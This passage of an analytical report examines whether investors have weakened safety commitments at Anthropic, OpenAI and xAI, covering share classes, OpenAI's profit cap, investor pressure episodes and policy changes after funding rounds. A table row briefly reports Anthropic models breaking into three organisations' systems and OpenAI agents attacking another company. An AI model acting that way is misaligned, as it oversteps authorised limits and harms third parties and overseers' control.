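Amazon and Google each own more of Anthropic than all seven founders combined, but their Class N shares give them no say in general votes. Delaware law makes some exceptions, such as for charter changes that harm one class of shares in particular. If Amazon or Google sells its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally become Class A shares, which carry ordinary votes.

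Google and Amazon also accepted limits on how much of Anthropic they could own. Court records that The New York Times obtained in 2025 showed that Google could own at most 15% of Anthropic and had no board seat or board observer. Amazon's financing agreement also limits its stake, but Amazon can waive that limit, so its main purpose can't be to protect Anthropic. A company may want to stay below a threshold for its own accounting or regulatory reasons.

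A shareholder without votes can still threaten to sell. According to Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*, Google and six other companies bought shares alongside the public offering without agreeing to hold them for a fixed period. Nearly all earlier shareholders have to wait before selling, and some large ones must hold part of their stock for up to a year. Even after that, sellers would probably have limited influence over a company with as much cash as Anthropic.

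### Rules that work against every investor

A rule that protects a company from investors who want faster profits also protects it from investors who want more caution. If safety-motivated investors bought 10% of Anthropic's Class A shares, they would have about 5% of the votes on general matters. A hedge fund that wanted faster releases would get the same votes from the same stake, and the founders could outvote either.

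In Broccardo and colleagues' model, small shareholders can vote to make a company clean up, but Anthropic's public shareholders lack that power. If its founders become less cautious, a large majority of outside investors could vote for more caution and still lose.

Shareholders have one legal right that requires no votes. Delaware lets them sue a public benefit corporation whose directors fail to balance profit, the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of stock. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares. OpenAI isn't listed, and 2% of it would cost $25 billion at its latest reported valuation.

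Tallinn or any other wealthy individual could therefore meet the requirement at Anthropic, but only the very largest shareholders could at OpenAI. A suit would be hard to win at either company. Delaware law protects directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it. A board that read the test results and released a model anyway would probably be protected. Investors who think the company is too cautious can bring the same kind of suit.

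### OpenAI's profit cap

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their original stake and expected to set lower caps in later rounds. The nonprofit's directors, who controlled the business, had no duty to increase shareholders' profits.

A cap on returns makes some risks less attractive to investors. Suppose a cautious plan is certain to return 50 times the investment, while a reckless plan has a one in four chance of returning 400 times and otherwise returns nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan returns 100 times the investment on average, so an investor who cares only about the average prefers it. A cap of 100 times lowers that average to 25, and the investor prefers the cautious plan.

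But the cap doesn't discourage risks whose payoff stays within it. If another reckless plan has a 60% chance of returning 100 times the investment, its average return is 60 times the investment with or without the cap, and the investor would choose it over the cautious plan. Few companies return 100 times an investor's money, so for most everyday decisions OpenAI's early investors had much the same incentives as other companies' early investors.

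### Why OpenAI removed the cap

Investors in OpenAI's two large rounds of 2024 and 2025 made their funding conditional on a restructuring. According to press reports at the time, those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years. SoftBank announced in March 2025 that its investment of up to $40 billion would shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI therefore stood to lose up to $26.6 billion, about twice what Microsoft had pledged by early 2023.

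These terms are strong evidence that investors changed OpenAI's legal form, but the investors had this power only because OpenAI needed their money. Its board gave that explanation in December 2024, when it wrote that the company had to raise more capital than it had imagined and that investors at this scale needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

Microsoft had accepted capped returns when it invested earlier, so investors didn't always insist on ordinary shares. Their terms became stricter as the sums grew. OpenAI could probably have found investors willing to accept the cap if it had needed only a few billion dollars. Even with its larger needs, it would not have been forced to remove the cap for money if the larger investors had accepted it. OpenAI's managers may also have wanted a more ordinary company. The deadlines show that investors pressed for the change, but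 not that OpenAI resisted.

OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. SoftBank still paid its full investment that December. Investors evidently cared more about removing the cap on their returns than about ending the nonprofit's control.

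Microsoft had separate leverage because the restructuring needed its agreement. Under the earlier contracts, the OpenAI nonprofit's board could decide alone that the company had built artificial general intelligence, and Microsoft's licence would not cover that system. The October 2025 deal protected Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, by requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any such announcement.

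Investors weakened one part of the structure that protects OpenAI's mission. This isn't yet evidence that they weakened the company's safety conduct, since a company can remove a profit cap and still test its models just as carefully.

### The attorneys general's safety conditions

The attorneys general attached safety conditions to OpenAI's October 2025 reorganisation. When directors of the for-profit company decide a safety or security question, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit can require safeguards and halt a release. OpenAI must also tell the Delaware attorney general in advance about major governance changes.

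On paper, OpenAI's rules are stricter than Anthropic's. They bar directors from weighing what a delay would cost shareholders, which Anthropic's directors are allowed to do. OpenAI's safety committee can also stop a model without the support of a seventh director.

In practice, the nonprofit's oversight depends largely on who sits on its board. When the deal closed, everyone on that board except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors would not sit on the company's board, but most of them still serve on both.

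State officials, not investors, obtained these conditions. OpenAI's early safety-motivated donors had no right to approve the restructuring. Their gifts mattered indirectly, because OpenAI had raised the money as a charity, which made it answerable to the attorneys general.

Investors may still put pressure on these terms. A critic told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. Such a request would be a clear test of the claim that investors erode a company's mission, because OpenAI would be seeking weaker safety terms to sell shares.

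### xAI's legal form and Musk's control

xAI also began as a benefit corporation. Musk registered it in Nevada in March 2023, which committed it to having a positive effect on society and the environment. CNBC reported in August 2025 that, according to state records, xAI had dropped this status by 9 May 2024. Its $6 billion funding round followed later that month.

No published evidence shows that the new investors asked for the change, though the timing would fit. Musk may just have wanted fewer obligations. The change probably made little difference to xAI's conduct, because benefit corporation law leaves directors so much freedom. But xAI gave up its formal commitment, while Anthropic kept one and OpenAI adopted one.

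Musk, xAI's founder and chief executive, controlled both companies when SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's listing that June kept him in control, as Reuters noted when comparing it with Anthropic's plan to share control among seven people.

SpaceX's ten-vote shares differ from Anthropic's Class F share because anyone holding them must also own part of the company. If one person held all the ten-vote shares and no others, and every other share had one vote, that person would need about 9.1% of the stock (just over one eleventh) for a majority. Anthropic's founders could sell all their ordinary shares and keep their 50.1%, as long as enough of them stayed eligible, but it takes four of them to use it, while Musk can act alone.

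Neither Anthropic nor xAI has a nonprofit or a state official with power over releases, and only Anthropic has a trust. Ordinary shareholders can't outvote the people in charge at either company, so shareholder votes are a poor explanation for any difference in how carefully the two behave. The founders' intentions and the companies' need for money are more plausible explanations.

### Influence through computing contracts

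Competition regulators have examined whether cloud companies can influence AI developers through contracts as well as votes. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff published a report on the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received significant equity, some rights to a share of revenue, and certain consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud services.

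The staff warned that these deals could make it more expensive for a developer to change suppliers and could give the cloud company sensitive technical and business information. A right to be consulted might give an investor early notice of a delayed release and a chance to argue against the delay. But the report was about competition and gave no example of a cloud company using such a right to change a safety decision.

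The UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined the same partnerships under merger law. It asked whether the investor had "material influence", the ability to affect the developer's commercial policy without controlling the developer. In November 2024 it found that Google had no such influence over Anthropic. It closed its inquiry into Amazon without deciding the question, because Anthropic's UK business was too small for the merger rules to apply.

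In March 2025, by contrast, the authority found that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, though it had not gained control. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board during those years, but OpenAI depended on it for money and computing power. Voting rights alone therefore don't fully measure an investor's influence.

The finding on Google is now two years old, and Anthropic has since promised its cloud suppliers far more money. According to the final prospectus figures that Bercea reports, its minimum commitments to Google and Microsoft rose by a combined total of about $9 billion in the three and a half weeks after the first public filing.

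These contracts don't obviously let suppliers punish Anthropic for caution, since the suppliers get paid whether or not it delays a model. A supplier has more leverage when Anthropic asks for more capacity, as it has done repeatedly in 2026. Having several suppliers reduces this leverage, because Anthropic can turn to Amazon if Google makes an unwelcome demand. However, moving large workloads between different kinds of chips takes time.

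OpenAI has also become less dependent on a single supplier. As part of the October 2025 deal, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it offer to supply new computing capacity before OpenAI could buy it elsewhere. In return, OpenAI committed to spend $250 billion on Azure.

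## Documented cases of investors pressing a company

Lawsuits and news reports have revealed four cases in which funders pressured OpenAI or Anthropic, or held a seat that allowed them to.

| Episode | What the funder wanted | Means of pressure | What the company did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk and OpenAI, 2017–2018 | Initial control of a new for-profit company, then a merger with Tesla | His donations | Refused and found other money | Emails from the time, sworn testimony |
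| Open Philanthropy and OpenAI, 2017–2021 | More attention to safety and governance | A board seat | No decision publicly traced to the seat | The funder's plans, but little on results |
| Microsoft, venture investors and OpenAI, November 2023 | Stability and Altman's return | Job offers, computing power, a pending share sale | Reinstated Altman and replaced most of the board | Testimony, text messages, press reports |
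| Anthropic's investors, February–March 2026 | A settlement with the Pentagon | Private appeals | Kept its limits and went to court | Mostly unnamed sources |

### Musk's bid for control of OpenAI

By 2017, OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they needed far more computing power. In emails that OpenAI (2024) later published, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, proposed going from 600 specialised chips to 5,000, at a cost of $12 million plus $5 million to $6 million to run them for a year. Musk was giving about $5 million a quarter, which would have covered that expansion. But Sutskever thought the hardware for artificial general intelligence might cost up to $10 billion, or 500 years of Musk's donations. In the summer of 2017, Musk and the other founders agreed to create a for-profit company, but they couldn't agree on who would control it.

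Altman testified in 2026 that Musk first suggested taking 90% of the equity, according to the German broadcaster DW. By September 2017, Musk wanted 50% to 60%. He also wanted to be chief executive and to appoint four directors, with the other three seats going to Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman. Musk expected the board to grow to about 16 members, which would have cut his share of the votes from 57% (4 of 7) to 25% (4 of 16).

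Musk's proposal included a rule that could have prevented this dilution of his majority. All but one of the existing directors had to approve each new one, so Musk's four appointees could have blocked every addition. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk told the jury his majority would have shrunk quickly. Altman testified that Musk wouldn't sign a contract to that effect, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

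On 20 September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that his terms gave him a path to absolute control over the technology. Musk replied nine minutes later that the discussions were over. He told them either to start their own company or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay.

Musk had spent the summer negotiating for a for-profit company that he would control, so this reply is not a clear case of enforcement, even though he was withholding donations to keep OpenAI nonprofit. By January 2018, he was proposing that OpenAI join Tesla, his listed car company. Sutskever and Brockman had already warned him that Tesla's duty to maximise shareholders' returns didn't fit OpenAI's mission.

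In this dispute, the founders appealed to the mission in arguing against their largest donor. In the same email, they admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had influenced their own decisions.

Musk's threat didn't work. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman covered the shortfall, according to OpenAI, and Musk kept paying the office rent until 2020. Musk left the board in February 2018. That December he told OpenAI it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". In 2019 OpenAI created its for-profit arm and took Microsoft's first $1 billion.

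Musk's departure may have made OpenAI more dependent on commercial investors. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘He wanted to be CEO’* that the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla linked his early investment to Musk's bid for control. But Musk's $20 million a year was far less than the billions both sides thought OpenAI needed, so the company would probably have sought commercial money even if he had kept donating.

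### What the 2026 trial settled

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had "stolen a charity". He asked for more than $100 billion in damages, payable to OpenAI's nonprofit, and for both men to be removed from their posts. OpenAI argued that he was trying to hold back a competitor of xAI.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI tested whether a donor can enforce a mission in court. Musk said he had given his $38 million on the conditions that OpenAI share its technology openly and remain a nonprofit. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the case go to trial. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reported her finding that Musk could try to enforce such conditions even though he had donated through an intermediary. She also called the evidence for the conditions unclear.

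OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that there was no record of a promise to stay a nonprofit forever, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Musk's side relied partly on a private note from November 2017, in which Brockman wrote that he didn't want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, and that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A B-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose. OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had taken passages from Brockman's journal out of context, and that Musk had agreed to a for-profit structure in 2017.

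The trial didn't resolve this disagreement, because the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* reports that the judge adopted the advisory jury's verdict and dismissed his claims. Fortune (2026) noted that the jury did not rule on the merits.

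The jury also didn't reach the question of whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its duties, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. That question matters to the claim that investors erode a company's mission, because it concerned an investor's part in OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit form.

The cut-off dates for Musk's claims ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, International Business Times reported in *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). A donor who waits years to see how far a charity will depart from its mission can lose the chance to sue. Musk has said he will appeal.

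The emails are good evidence of what Musk asked for, because he wrote them years before the lawsuit. But OpenAI chose which ones to publish, and the witnesses had a lot at stake. One of Musk's answers is more credible because it didn't help him. When Savitt asked whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk, Musk said it created some risk, and he agreed that xAI had the same problem. He said he objected to turning a charity into a business.

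### Open Philanthropy's board seat

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant put its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, on OpenAI's board to argue for more work on safety and policy, but he had only one vote. The prospect of renewal gave him some extra leverage until the three-year grant ran out in 2020.

Open Philanthropy described what it hoped to achieve through the partnership, but it doesn't appear to have published an assessment that names a decision OpenAI made differently because of the board seat.

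While Karnofsky was a director, OpenAI created its for-profit arm and accepted Microsoft's first investment, and Dario Amodei and other staff who doubted its approach to safety left. Karnofsky's board seat didn't prevent any of this, but his votes aren't public, and he may have supported the new structure or helped to secure its safeguards, such as the profit cap.

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined that September and in effect took his place. Two years later she was one of the four directors who dismissed Altman. Any large effect the seat had on OpenAI came after the grant had ended and the funder's own director had left.

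### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. It said he had not been consistently candid with the directors but gave no details. Altman told a court in 2026 that the board had given him little more explanation than that, according to Quartz (2026). Former directors testified that they had acted because of a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. Sutskever, who also voted to dismiss him, said he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year.

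The evidence that the board dismissed Altman to stop something dangerous is weak, though many people outside the company assumed it had. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI hired to review the dismissal, concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust had caused it, not worries about product safety or the pace of development. New directors who had joined as part of the deal to bring Altman back oversaw the review, so its conclusion isn't fully independent. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

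Both accounts can be true. Directors who can't trust what a chief executive tells them can't check whether the company is being careful, even if they don't object to any particular model. Altman's dismissal was about oversight, which affects safety, but there is no known evidence that investors helped reinstate him so that OpenAI could release a model the board wanted to hold back.

Microsoft wanted to protect a business that depended on OpenAI. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Microsoft had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams and taken on "a massive dependency" on OpenAI, GeekWire reported. He said he couldn't get OpenAI's directors to explain clearly why they had dismissed Sam Altman, and he feared that OpenAI's employees would leave together, according to Courthouse News.

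Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but it could offer Altman and his colleagues jobs. Nadella tried to hire Altman and Brockman, partly to stop them from starting a new company or joining Google. He also said publicly that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". According to The American Bazaar, he told the court that he had meant the remark to reassure customers that their products would keep working.

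Microsoft's executives also discussed who should sit on the new board. GeekWire reported that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, in a text conversation that included Altman. Greene never joined the board, though the messages don't prove that Scott's objection was the reason. They do show an investor without a vote advising a dismissed chief executive on who should supervise him.

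Less is documented about the venture investors. On 20 November 2023, Fortune reported that OpenAI's investors were pushing for Altman's return and that the board might change as a result. The investors could not appoint directors, but Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt.

The staff's threat was the most serious. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed. Many employees held equity and could have sold some of it in the planned deal, so they had a financial reason to want Altman back. They may also have been loyal to him or angry about his unexplained dismissal.

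Employees could have threatened to leave without Microsoft's offer, but the offer made their threat more credible by giving them an obvious place to go together. The offer put pressure on OpenAI mainly because the employees were willing to leave. If they had been indifferent, Microsoft would have gained two executives and OpenAI could have carried on under someone else. Many employees also had the same interest as the investors because they stood to receive money from Thrive's planned purchase.

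Altman returned after five days. Toner, Sutskever and Tasha McCauley, who had all voted against him, left the board. Of the four cases, this is the clearest evidence that investors helped overturn a decision by the people responsible for a lab's mission. It also shows that a board with full legal power over a company can lose to people who have no votes but can take the staff with them.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

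In early 2026, the US Defense Department wanted AI suppliers to accept "all lawful uses" of their models. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous weapons. Defense officials thought the exceptions were unnecessary because the law already prohibited those uses. According to Constantin's *Anthropic* (2026), emails a court later released show that the two sides were fighting over these limits, not over the military's access to Claude.

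On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which he said would bar all government contractors from using Anthropic's products in any part of their business. President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Claude within six months. OpenAI signed its own classified deal the same day and said it included the same two limits.

The designation worried investors more than the loss of the military contract. The contract was worth $200 million, about 1% of Anthropic's $19 billion annual revenue rate. But business customers provided about 80% of revenue, or about $15 billion a year at that rate, and many of them might have had to choose between Claude and their government work.

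Two news reports on 4 March described what the investors did. Reuters' *Big Tech Group Supports Anthropic in Pentagon Fight* (2026), citing seven unnamed people, reported that Amodei had discussed the dispute with major investors and partners, including Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq had also contacted Anthropic's executives. Investors told the company they supported it but wanted a solution, and some were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised officials. One person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". Other investors were using their contacts in the Trump administration to calm the dispute.

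In the second report, *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, Albergotti (2026) looked at what investors were willing to do in public. Albergotti wrote that Hegseth and Jassy had discussed Anthropic at a meeting and that Jassy had declined to take its side. But one investor said that speaking up might make things worse, and another said that Anthropic had asked investors to stay quiet. Amazon and Nvidia did belong to an industry group that sent a letter expressing concern about the designation, though the letter didn't name Anthropic.

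The two reports are compatible, since investors can lobby in private and say nothing in public. Neither reported that an investor had asked Anthropic to drop its two limits. Some investors thought Amodei couldn't give way without losing employees and customers whom his stance had attracted. Claude had just become the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Holding firm had commercial benefits as well as costs.

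Anthropic had already said that it could not in good conscience accept the Pentagon's terms and that it would challenge any designation in court. On 3 March, Amodei told investors that the company would keep looking for a solution, but Anthropic didn't give up either limit. The investors may have influenced its tone or negotiating tactics, but they didn't change its position on how the military could use Claude.

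Anthropic was in a good position to resist pressure from investors. It had raised $30 billion in February, so no investor could threaten it with an immediate shortage of cash. Its refusal did not deter new investment either. In May it raised another $65 billion at more than twice its February valuation, with Amazon among the investors. Rapid revenue growth probably explains the higher valuation better than admiration for its stance, but investors who disliked the stance could have declined to invest.

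Open Magazine's *The Claude War* reports that in August 2026 federal judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on free speech grounds and found that the government had retaliated against it. The ruling concerned what the government may do to a company that disagrees with it, and had no bearing on what investors may ask for. It also didn't restore the work Anthropic had lost. Constantin's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026) reports that in September a senior Pentagon official confirmed that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI workload had left Anthropic.

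The evidence of what investors did in this dispute is weaker than the evidence of what Musk did in 2017, because it comes mostly from unnamed people who may have wanted to influence the negotiations. But it is publicly known that Anthropic refused and that it raised money afterwards. Together, these facts are evidence against a strong version of the erosion claim, that a company weakens its safeguards whenever its investors become nervous. They don't show what Anthropic would have done if it had been short of cash.

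### The missing cases

There is no well-documented case of a safety-motivated backer publicly forcing one of these companies to delay a model, add a safeguard or keep a commitment. Musk's lawsuit comes closest in form, because a donor sued to enforce a mission, but he lost and owned a competitor. Jaan Tallinn publicly criticised Anthropic over the pause letter, and the company didn't change its position. Neither Reuters nor Albergotti named an early safety-motivated backer on either side of the Pentagon dispute.

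No xAI investor is known to have objected publicly over safety either, even after xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report in July 2025. Valor, the Qatar Investment Authority, MGX and Nvidia had all invested by then. Since Musk controlled the company, their main option was to withhold new money, but all four took part in the $20 billion round about six months later. They may not have cared about the missing report, or they may have complained privately and accepted Musk's answer.

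Investors have reasons to keep their objections private. A shareholder who publicly calls a company unsafe may lower the value of its own shares, and may lose access to information or a place in the next funding round. Contracts often require investors to keep what they learn confidential. If a company gives in to investors, its managers have little reason to say who persuaded them.

Much of what we know about Musk's demands and Microsoft's messages became public because Musk sued OpenAI. No comparable trial has revealed Anthropic's or xAI's correspondence with their investors, so OpenAI may look more subject to investor pressure partly because outsiders have seen more of its records.

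The lack of public reports is decent evidence against frequent private pressure for safety, but it is consistent with a few important conversations, such as a call from Tallinn to Amodei in 2021. Suppose each private objection has a 10% chance of becoming public, independently of the others. If backers made five objections, the chance that none became public is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If they made 20, it falls to about 12%.

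## Safety decisions before and after large funding rounds

Even if investors rarely object in public, the timing of a company's safety decisions may be evidence of their influence. AI companies raise money and revise their policies so often, though, that some are bound to weaken a safety policy days after raising billions of dollars by coincidence, even if they appear to have done it for their investors.

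### What the comparison needs

A before-and-after comparison needs a dated funding event, a dated decision and a reason to think that nothing else changed at the same time. AI companies rarely meet the last condition, because their competitors, their models and the law keep changing. One remedy, which economists call difference in differences, is to compare the company with a similar one that raised no money. Suppose a lab's safety score falls by 10 points after a funding round, while a rival that raised nothing falls by 8 over the same months. If the two labs would otherwise have followed the same path, the round accounts for 2 points of the fall.

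Announcement dates can also be misleading, because investors negotiate for weeks before a company announces a round, and a new policy can take months to write. Managers might loosen a policy early to attract investors, or wait until the money has arrived.

A policy change can easily follow a funding deal by coincidence. Between January 2025 and June 2026, a period of 546 days, Anthropic announced six large funding deals. The 12 days after each deal add up to 72 days, so a policy change on a random date had about a 13% chance of falling in one of those 12-day windows. With 30-day windows, the chance rises to about a third.

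| Funding event | Safety decision | What else had changed |
|---|---|---|
| FTX goes bankrupt, November 2022 | Anthropic publishes its first Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and Google and Spark Capital invested in Anthropic |
| FTX's estate sells its Anthropic shares, March to June 2024 | Anthropic makes the policy more flexible, October 2024 | Amazon had become Anthropic's largest funder |
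| SoftBank agrees to lead OpenAI's round of up to $40 billion, 31 March 2025 | OpenAI revises its Preparedness Framework, 15 April 2025 | OpenAI was trying to restructure |
| xAI announces a $20 billion round, 6 January 2026 | xAI restricts Grok's image tools, 9 and 14 January 2026 | Regulators opened investigations |
| Anthropic announces a $30 billion round, 12 February 2026 | Anthropic replaces its pledge to pause, 24 February 2026 | Staff had worked on the change for a year, and the Pentagon dispute was coming to a head |
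| OpenAI completes a $122 billion round, March 2026 | OpenAI publishes a Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 | California and the EU had new legal requirements |
| Anthropic prepares its listing, summer 2026 | Anthropic announces pauses in some training and evaluations, 31 August 2026 | Its models had broken into three organisations' systems |
| OpenAI seeks about $30 billion, September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September 2026 | Its agents had attacked another company |

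### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. Until February 2026, it consisted mainly of if-then rules. For example, if a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have specified safeguards in place.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards kept the risks acceptable. The company promised to "pause training" if a model in training became as capable as one that needed better security than Anthropic had. The pause would last until that security was ready.

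Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, replaced this with promises that depend on what competitors do. They apply only to very capable models, such as one that could fit two years of recent AI progress into a single year.

| Situation when safeguards aren't ready | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause | Delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
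| Every close competitor has strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A close competitor lacks strong safeguards | Pause, unless Anthropic uses an exception to lower its requirements | No promise to delay |

The last situation matters most because Anthropic thought it likely to arise. Anthropic said it made the change because pausing alone could make the world less safe. It argued that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and that careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

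Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in its announcement: its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet some of the strictest requirements on its own. As an example of the last, it cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is not currently possible.

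Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison published by the research organisation GovAI, that when Anthropic dropped its pledge, it kept its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about future ones. The old pledge already had a footnoted exception for cases where a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards. The 2023 policy limited this exception to an "extreme emergency", but Anthropic widened it in October 2024. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, but they think dropping the pledge makes the company more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have damaged its reputation.

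The drafting history is the best evidence that the February round didn't cause the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that he led the work on the new policy and began pushing for it in February 2025, a year before the round. Open Philanthropy had earlier placed him on OpenAI's board to argue for safety. If commercial investors wanted the pledge gone, they had an ally among the safety-motivated backers. But Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, who owns a large stake in the company, so he isn't a neutral witness.

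Karnofsky's account shows how commercial pressure can affect safety work without any investor making a demand. Under the old policy, if Anthropic found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, which he thought could be "extremely damaging to the company". He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models fell short of those thresholds. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result, and he presents the new policy as a way to make its risk assessments more honest.

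He also argues that a pause by one company alone would encourage other developers and probably improve "their fundraising and recruiting prospects". Investors therefore influenced his reasoning because they might fund other developers instead. This fits a mild version of the erosion claim, in which a company that competes for capital can't keep promises that its rivals don't make.

The order of events makes it less likely that investors demanded the change. The old pledge was still in force when Anthropic (2026) announced the round. If the pledge had put investors off, Anthropic would have had reason to remove it before asking for their money. It could have told them privately that the change was coming, but no public evidence shows that it did. Both Anthropic and GIC (2026), one of the lead investors, said the money would pay for research, products and infrastructure.

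Companies with other sources of money made similar changes. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed commitments to pause. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab get most of their money from their parent companies' advertising businesses, so they don't depend on private funding rounds. Competition and the political climate, which affected all four companies, explain these changes better than one funding round at Anthropic does.

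This comparison doesn't rule out investor pressure as a cause in general, because Google and Meta have shareholders who want them to keep up, and some companies may have copied Anthropic. Anthropic's trustees didn't prevent the change. Under both versions of the policy, the board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before approving a revision, but the trust had no veto. Its advice isn't public.

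### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's policy, 15 days after announcing the SoftBank round. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, published in Fortune, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. They also reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium risk". That limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so the old framework already allowed OpenAI to release a dangerous model once safeguards had reduced its risk to medium or lower.

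OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the revision strengthened the requirements for reducing severe risks. Outside experts were divided, though some welcomed the clearer categories and the attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent review, found the new structure more sensible and praised the framework's coverage of the dangers of using misaligned models inside the company. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it didn't say how confident OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

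The revision also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections. OpenAI could do so only if overall risk didn't increase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Anthropic had widened a similar exception of its own six months earlier. The two companies had different main investors, so competition or imitation is a more plausible explanation for the similarity than a demand from SoftBank.

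SoftBank had leverage at the time because it could still cut its investment if OpenAI failed to restructure. But that condition concerned OpenAI's legal form, and no published evidence shows that SoftBank asked for a weaker safety framework. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which may be better evidence of erosion because they concern conduct. However, competition with other labs could also explain the shorter reviews, and the trend began long before SoftBank's round.

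OpenAI's other rounds don't show a consistent pattern. It raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 and left its Preparedness Framework unchanged for the next six months. About two months after completing its $122 billion round in March 2026, OpenAI (2026) published an additional document to show how its practices met new laws in California and the EU, and said the framework remained the foundation of its approach. If large investments routinely led OpenAI to weaken its safety rules, a clear example should have followed its largest round.

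### The pauses of summer 2026 and the shelved model

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work while seeking investors. Anthropic had already filed confidentially for its stock market listing. On 31 August it announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

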